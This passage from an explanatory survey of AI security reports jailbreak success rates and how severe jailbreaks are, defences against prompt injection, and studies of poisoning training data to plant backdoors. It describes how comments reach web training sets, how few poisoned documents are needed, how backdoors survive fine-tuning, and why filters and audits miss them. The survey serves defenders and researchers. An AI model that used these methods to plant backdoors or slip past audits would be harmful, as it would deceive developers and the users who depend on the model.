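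These prices are useful for comparing models, since every model faced the same attacks, but they don't measure what a determined attacker would have to spend. The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit for one search method, and finding no successful attack in 1,000 random tries is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. More importantly, the test left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because they were too expensive to run at this scale. Such attacks raised the success rate against Spotlighting from 1% to over 95%. Once someone finds a jailbreak, others can also copy it for free until the developer blocks it.

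FAR.AI nonetheless drew a strong conclusion in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026): "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." It argues that two companies stopped every attack in the test with publicly known methods, so the other two could have done the same. Grok's history supports this. Between versions 4.3 and 4.5, the number of expert combinations that worked for biology fell from ten to zero, while the other four domains stayed about as weak or got worse, which looks like the result of work on biology alone.

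Nasr and colleagues apply a stricter standard. They argue that no experiment can prove a defence robust, and that the best evidence its designers can offer is that they tried as hard as possible to break it and failed. By this standard, FAR.AI's test shows that Grok and Gemini were weak, but not that Claude and GPT were strong. Companies seem able to stop easy, familiar attacks if they choose to. It is less clear that any company could stop a skilled attacker with plenty of time, and Davies thought the field was "a long way from cracking it".

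Newer models still sometimes obey attackers. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance of a single jailbreak attempt succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra, or 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. A single success is easier to get than a universal jailbreak. In Gray Swan's November contest, which covered 24 models, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

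### Grading jailbreaks by severity

A count of jailbreaks doesn't measure how much harm each could do, and researchers and companies often disagree about that harm. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, FAR.AI head Adam Gleave and a co-author complain that companies listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity and don't promise to act on them.

Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks in July 2026. It has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

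- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

If the first score is zero, the level is zero. Otherwise the four scores add up to a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

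In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, proposed an industry scale that grades jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, their scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It is modeled on CVSS, the system security engineers use to score ordinary software flaws.

### Models that anyone can download

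Most of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model and run it themselves. They can leave out the classifiers or train the model further until it no longer refuses. Nobody monitors what they do, and the developer can't recall a copy to fix it. Davies saw much less progress in protecting these models, which are 15 times easier to break than closed ones, according to the summary of his talk.

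Jailbreaking has become ordinary enough that FAR.AI used it in its own research. Timm and colleagues needed hundreds of realistic harmful requests for their test, so they had a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, write most of them. They also used open-weight models to rate the requests, because closed models often refused to.

Open-weight models can also help people attack closed ones. Some jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models worked immediately on leading systems, according to CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026). As with adversarial images, this transfer lets attackers practise on their own computers, where nobody is monitoring them.

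### Defending against planted instructions

Prompt injection is in one respect easier to defend against than jailbreaking, because the defender may only need to know where an instruction came from. Stopping a jailbreak requires judging whether a request is harmful, which can be hard even for an expert.

Developers therefore train models to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and text from a web page or document has no authority, so the model should treat it only as information. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on this ranking but 97.13% of indirect injections, which are instructions planted in such text (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). About one injection in 35 still succeeded, which is a lot because an attacker can plant the same text on thousands of pages.

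A model's resistance to injection can improve without its resistance to misuse improving too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did at least as well as Claude Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. But when Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

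Very low attack success rates can also mislead. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how an outside firm ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and reported a success rate of 0.00%, and how a researcher's targeted attack then worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. In autumn 2026, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reported successful injections against leading models from every provider it tested, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is a security company with an interest in finding such problems, but its result agrees with the others.

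Another approach is to limit the damage when an injection does fool the model. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a client's address in an email and send the client a report. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan to open the email, extract the address, and send the report. A second model reads the email, but it can't take any actions and can return only an address. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the email to delete the user's files, nothing happens, because the plan doesn't include deleting files and the second model can't delete anything.

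The planted text could still make the second model return the wrong address, and the report would go to the attacker. Ordinary software can reduce this risk by checking each action against a fixed rule, such as "never send a report to an address outside the client list". A program can check this rule because it is exact, unlike "the model never helps a criminal". None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke restricted the agent's actions in this way.

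These restrictions make agents less useful. Users can approve risky actions one by one, but that soon becomes tedious, and Claude Code now replaces many approval requests with an automatic check by default. A fixed plan works only when the steps are known before the agent reads anything. An agent that fixes the problems customers describe in support tickets must take some direction from the tickets, which anyone, including an attacker, can write.

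## How much training data must an attacker control?

An attacker who gets text into a model's training data can change the model itself, for everyone who uses it, whereas a planted instruction misleads an agent only when the agent reads it. Developers train a language model in two broad stages, and attackers can poison either one. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, mostly web pages. In *fine-tuning*, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions, refuses harmful requests or uses tools.

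An attacker may want to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a *trigger*, such as a specific phrase. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so it passes ordinary tests of ability and safety. A tester would find the trigger only by luck. Even a tester who knew that it was a string of ten letters would have about 141 trillion possibilities to search.

### How poison gets in

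The Berkeley agenda worried in 2017 about systems that learn from untrustworthy sources, and pretraining now draws on much of the public web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on a web page would end up in a training set. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments in the archived copies with poisoned ones. They then put the pages through the published cleaning steps behind Dolma 3, a large open training set. The comment survived the conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters for length, language and quality. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

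0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they failed as a route because the archive saves pages before the advertisements load.

Fine-tuning data is harder to reach because developers often assemble it privately, but many also use outside contractors or download data published by strangers. In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can make coding agents run an attacker's program. An attacker may not even need to interfere with training. One route, according to Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, is to publish a poisoned adapter, a small add-on file that changes a model's behaviour, and wait for people to install it.

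### 250 documents

Researchers used to describe the strength of a poisoning attack by the share of the training data it needed. An attack that needs 0.1% looks less practical as models grow, because 0.1% of a larger training set is more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether attackers need a fixed share.

Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (or weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data. They tried each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and ran each setup three times, for 72 models in all. The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make the model produce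 gibberish when the trigger appeared.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, although the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so the attacker contributed

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

The poisoned documents contained 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter models and 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest models. The share fell more than twentyfold while the number of poisoned documents stayed the same.

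Combined with the estimate of Graf and colleagues, this gives a rough idea of the work involved. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 documents into the training set, which automated commenting software could do. Most of those attempts would fail because the page takes no comments. An attacker who skipped such pages would need to try only about 6,300, if every site accepted the comment and nobody deleted it before the next crawl.

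There are several reasons for caution. Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers thought their gibberish example was unlikely to pose significant risks in leading models. Even 13 billion parameters is small compared with those models. Further training on clean text weakened a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a product.

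### From gibberish to commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this a year later with a much more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then fine-tuned each model, using only clean data, into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. Fine-tuning included imitating examples, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run a command that gave the attacker access to the user's machine.

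Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, which an attacker would have to put where the agent will read it, for instance by prompt injection. The other was an ordinary string that a particular victim's requests would naturally contain, so the attacker would not have to deliver it. They ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted the attack as successful if it ran the command at least once.

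| Parameters | Success with the ordinary string | Success with the rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures look high because they count 32 runs as one try, which succeeds if the agent runs the command even once. An agent that ran the command in only 7% of runs on every prompt would score about 90%. But the measure suits the threat, because a popular agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

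Ordinary tests showed no sign of the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. The poisoned agents almost never ran the command without the trigger. Clean fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor either. With the ordinary string, the attack's success rate at the largest model size was 92.0% after the first stage of fine-tuning and 92.7% after the last.

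These agents were trained on far more poison than the models in the gibberish experiment, since 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million. The lowest rate Hu and colleagues tried was 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the earlier 420,000. At that dose, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% for a matching model at the full dose. The 1.4% comes from a single model, and a dose twenty times larger worked on 0.8%, so neither number is precise. Still, a few hundred thousand poisoned tokens seem to work much better for causing gibberish than for causing a specific action that must survive fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective ordinary string at low doses.

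It is also unclear how vulnerable much larger models are. Hu and colleagues found that bigger models were easier to poison and expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues found the reverse after clean fine-tuning. They poisoned models to favour one company over a competitor, without using a trigger. Before fine-tuning, poisoning 0.1% of the training data shifted the preference by about 20 percentage points at every model size. After clean fine-tuning, a shift of 7.4 points remained in the smallest model (65 million parameters), but only 2.6 points in the largest (1.3 billion). One possible reason for the difference between the studies is that clean fine-tuning repeatedly trains a model's ordinary answers and so can correct them, but may never change how it responds to a trigger. Li and colleagues tested a range of fine-tuning attacks and found no steady relationship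 between size and vulnerability.

### Does the count matter, or the share?

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered in fine-tuning as well as pretraining. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

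Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, reached the opposite result with a subtler attack. They instructed one model to admire something, such as Catholicism, while giving short answers to everyday requests. They then removed every answer in which software could detect the admiration. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still picked up the preference, and often named Catholicism when asked for their favourite religion. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with twice as many of each, in which the poisoned share was still 40%.

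The difference probably has to do with the trigger. Clean data that never contains the trigger doesn't train the model to unlearn what it means, however much of that data there is. But a general bias in favour of Catholicism affects every answer, so each clean example moves the model back towards its usual style.

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, and every request for a list included the same first name, which served as the trigger. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written without the instruction or the name, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts containing the name and on none of the others.

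Their explanation is that the poisoned lists leave the model with two suspects. Number lists and the name always appear together, so the German habit could belong to either, and training tends to attach it to the lists, the more prominent feature. Clean lists rule that out, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for the fraction of the habit that the trigger brings out:

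L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)).

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n꜀ is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the habit to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015, which raises L to 76%.

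As clean data grows, that last term vanishes and L depends only on nₚ, the number of poisoned examples. The formula therefore also fits the finding of Souly and colleagues, although it was developed for a different experiment. It does not explain why a large enough number of poisoned examples can work with no clean data, as happened with another model.

| Planted behaviour | Stage | Trigger | What success depended on |
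|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Pretraining | Yes | Count |
| Obeying harmful requests | Fine-tuning | Yes | Count |
| Answering in German | Fine-tuning | Yes | Count, plus enough similar clean data |
| Liking a religion | Fine-tuning | No | Share |

The stage of training can't be the whole explanation, since both answers occur in fine-tuning. The trigger could explain all four rows, but these experiments also differ in their models and in how visible the poison is, and no team varied only the trigger. An earlier result that Clarke and colleagues cite doesn't fit the trigger explanation, because a backdoor planted in the human preference ratings used for fine-tuning failed when less than about 5% of the ratings were poisoned.

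An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything also seems to need control of a substantial share of its training data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that the damage to a model's general quality grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share, with an exponent that depends on the model's size and how long it has trained.

### Defending the training data

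Jailbreak attackers can study a defence before designing an attack to beat it. Poisoning partly reverses that order. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker must commit to the poisoned text first, and the defender can then inspect the data and the trained model.

One approach is to track where data came from. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the rest of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, and comparing copies of a page over time to find text that strangers have added. These proposals are sensible, but none of these studies measured how much poison they would stop. Tracing a bad source is also less useful than the Berkeley agenda suggested, because removing its influence from a large model may require repeating pretraining.

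Filtering has been tested much more, with poor results against subtle attacks. In the study by Graf and colleagues, ordinary quality filters rejected about 94% of pages with poisoned comments and about 93% of pages with natural ones. The filters removed pages for low quality, and the poison made almost no difference. An attacker can make up for such losses by posting more poisoned comments.

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that work on the training data, including a control that just deleted a tenth of the examples at random. None reliably stopped their attack. The other defences included searching for unusual word counts or statistical outliers, and having a second model paraphrase every answer. The defender sometimes had unrealistic advantages. One filter was a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted, yet it flagged only 1.4% of the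 pro-Catholic examples. After this filtering, GPT-4.1 still named Catholicism in 66% of answers, about the same as after random deletion. Another filter, trained on samples of the actual poison, stopped one of the attack's four versions.

The same filters easily caught cruder attacks, including every example of one that relied on a conspicuous trigger word. The informed filter was also at a disadvantage because Draganov and colleagues had used the same model to remove suspicious answers when they made the poison, though this is a fair test against an adaptive attack. However, the main experiments used datasets that were entirely poisoned, and a version with a trigger used one that was half poisoned. Few outsiders could supply so much of a developer's fine-tuning data, though someone who publishes a popular dataset could.

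A developer might instead test a suspicious dataset by training a small model on it. The German experiment shows how this test can miss poisoned data, since the 5,000 poisoned lists had no effect until they were combined with clean ones.

Rewriting training data protects against backdoors better than most filters do. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had a language model rewrite every training example before fine-tuning, using similar, harmless examples as a guide. Across five known backdoor attacks on four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the average attack success rate fell from 74.6% to 30.7%. Rewriting without the harmless examples reduced it to 40.2%, and the best defence that did not use rewriting reduced it to 49.0%. In one timed test, rewriting made the whole process 38% longer, while the best defence without rewriting made it about seven times as long.

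An attack that still works nearly a third of the time can still do harm, and the five attacks were not designed to survive rewriting. Poison in a text's meaning is more likely to survive. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from unnatural text, such as gibberish, but kept about two-thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's beliefs. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, paraphrasing lowered the rate at which GPT-4.1 named Catholicism, but only to 44%.

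Auditing the trained model is the last chance to find poison before release. Draganov and colleagues asked models about their preferences and used another model to judge the answers. The judge flagged every test of a model poisoned to favor Ronald Reagan unconditionally, but also 30% of tests of a clean model. It did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing program, barely distinguished either kind of poisoned model from a clean one.

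Hu and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring an agent's actions as well as its training data. A backdoored agent must eventually try to run the attacker's command, so the same restrictions that limit the damage from prompt injection can also stop it, even if nobody knows the trigger. These restrictions offer little protection against a backdoor that makes a model give biased advice or write subtly flawed code, because no single action reveals it.

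### Has anyone poisoned a deployed model?

There appears to be no well-documented case of an attacker planting a backdoor in a deployed frontier model through its training data. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) claimed to have found a real-world case of poisoning, but acknowledged that few had been well documented. Reports of attempts are easier to find. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who openly want to make these systems useless. An OECD incident database entry, *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), describes a covert trade in planting false data and backdoors in Chinese models. The entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it is weak evidence that any particular model was compromised.

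The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents matched clean ones on every ordinary test, so a developer whose model had a similar backdoor might not know about it.
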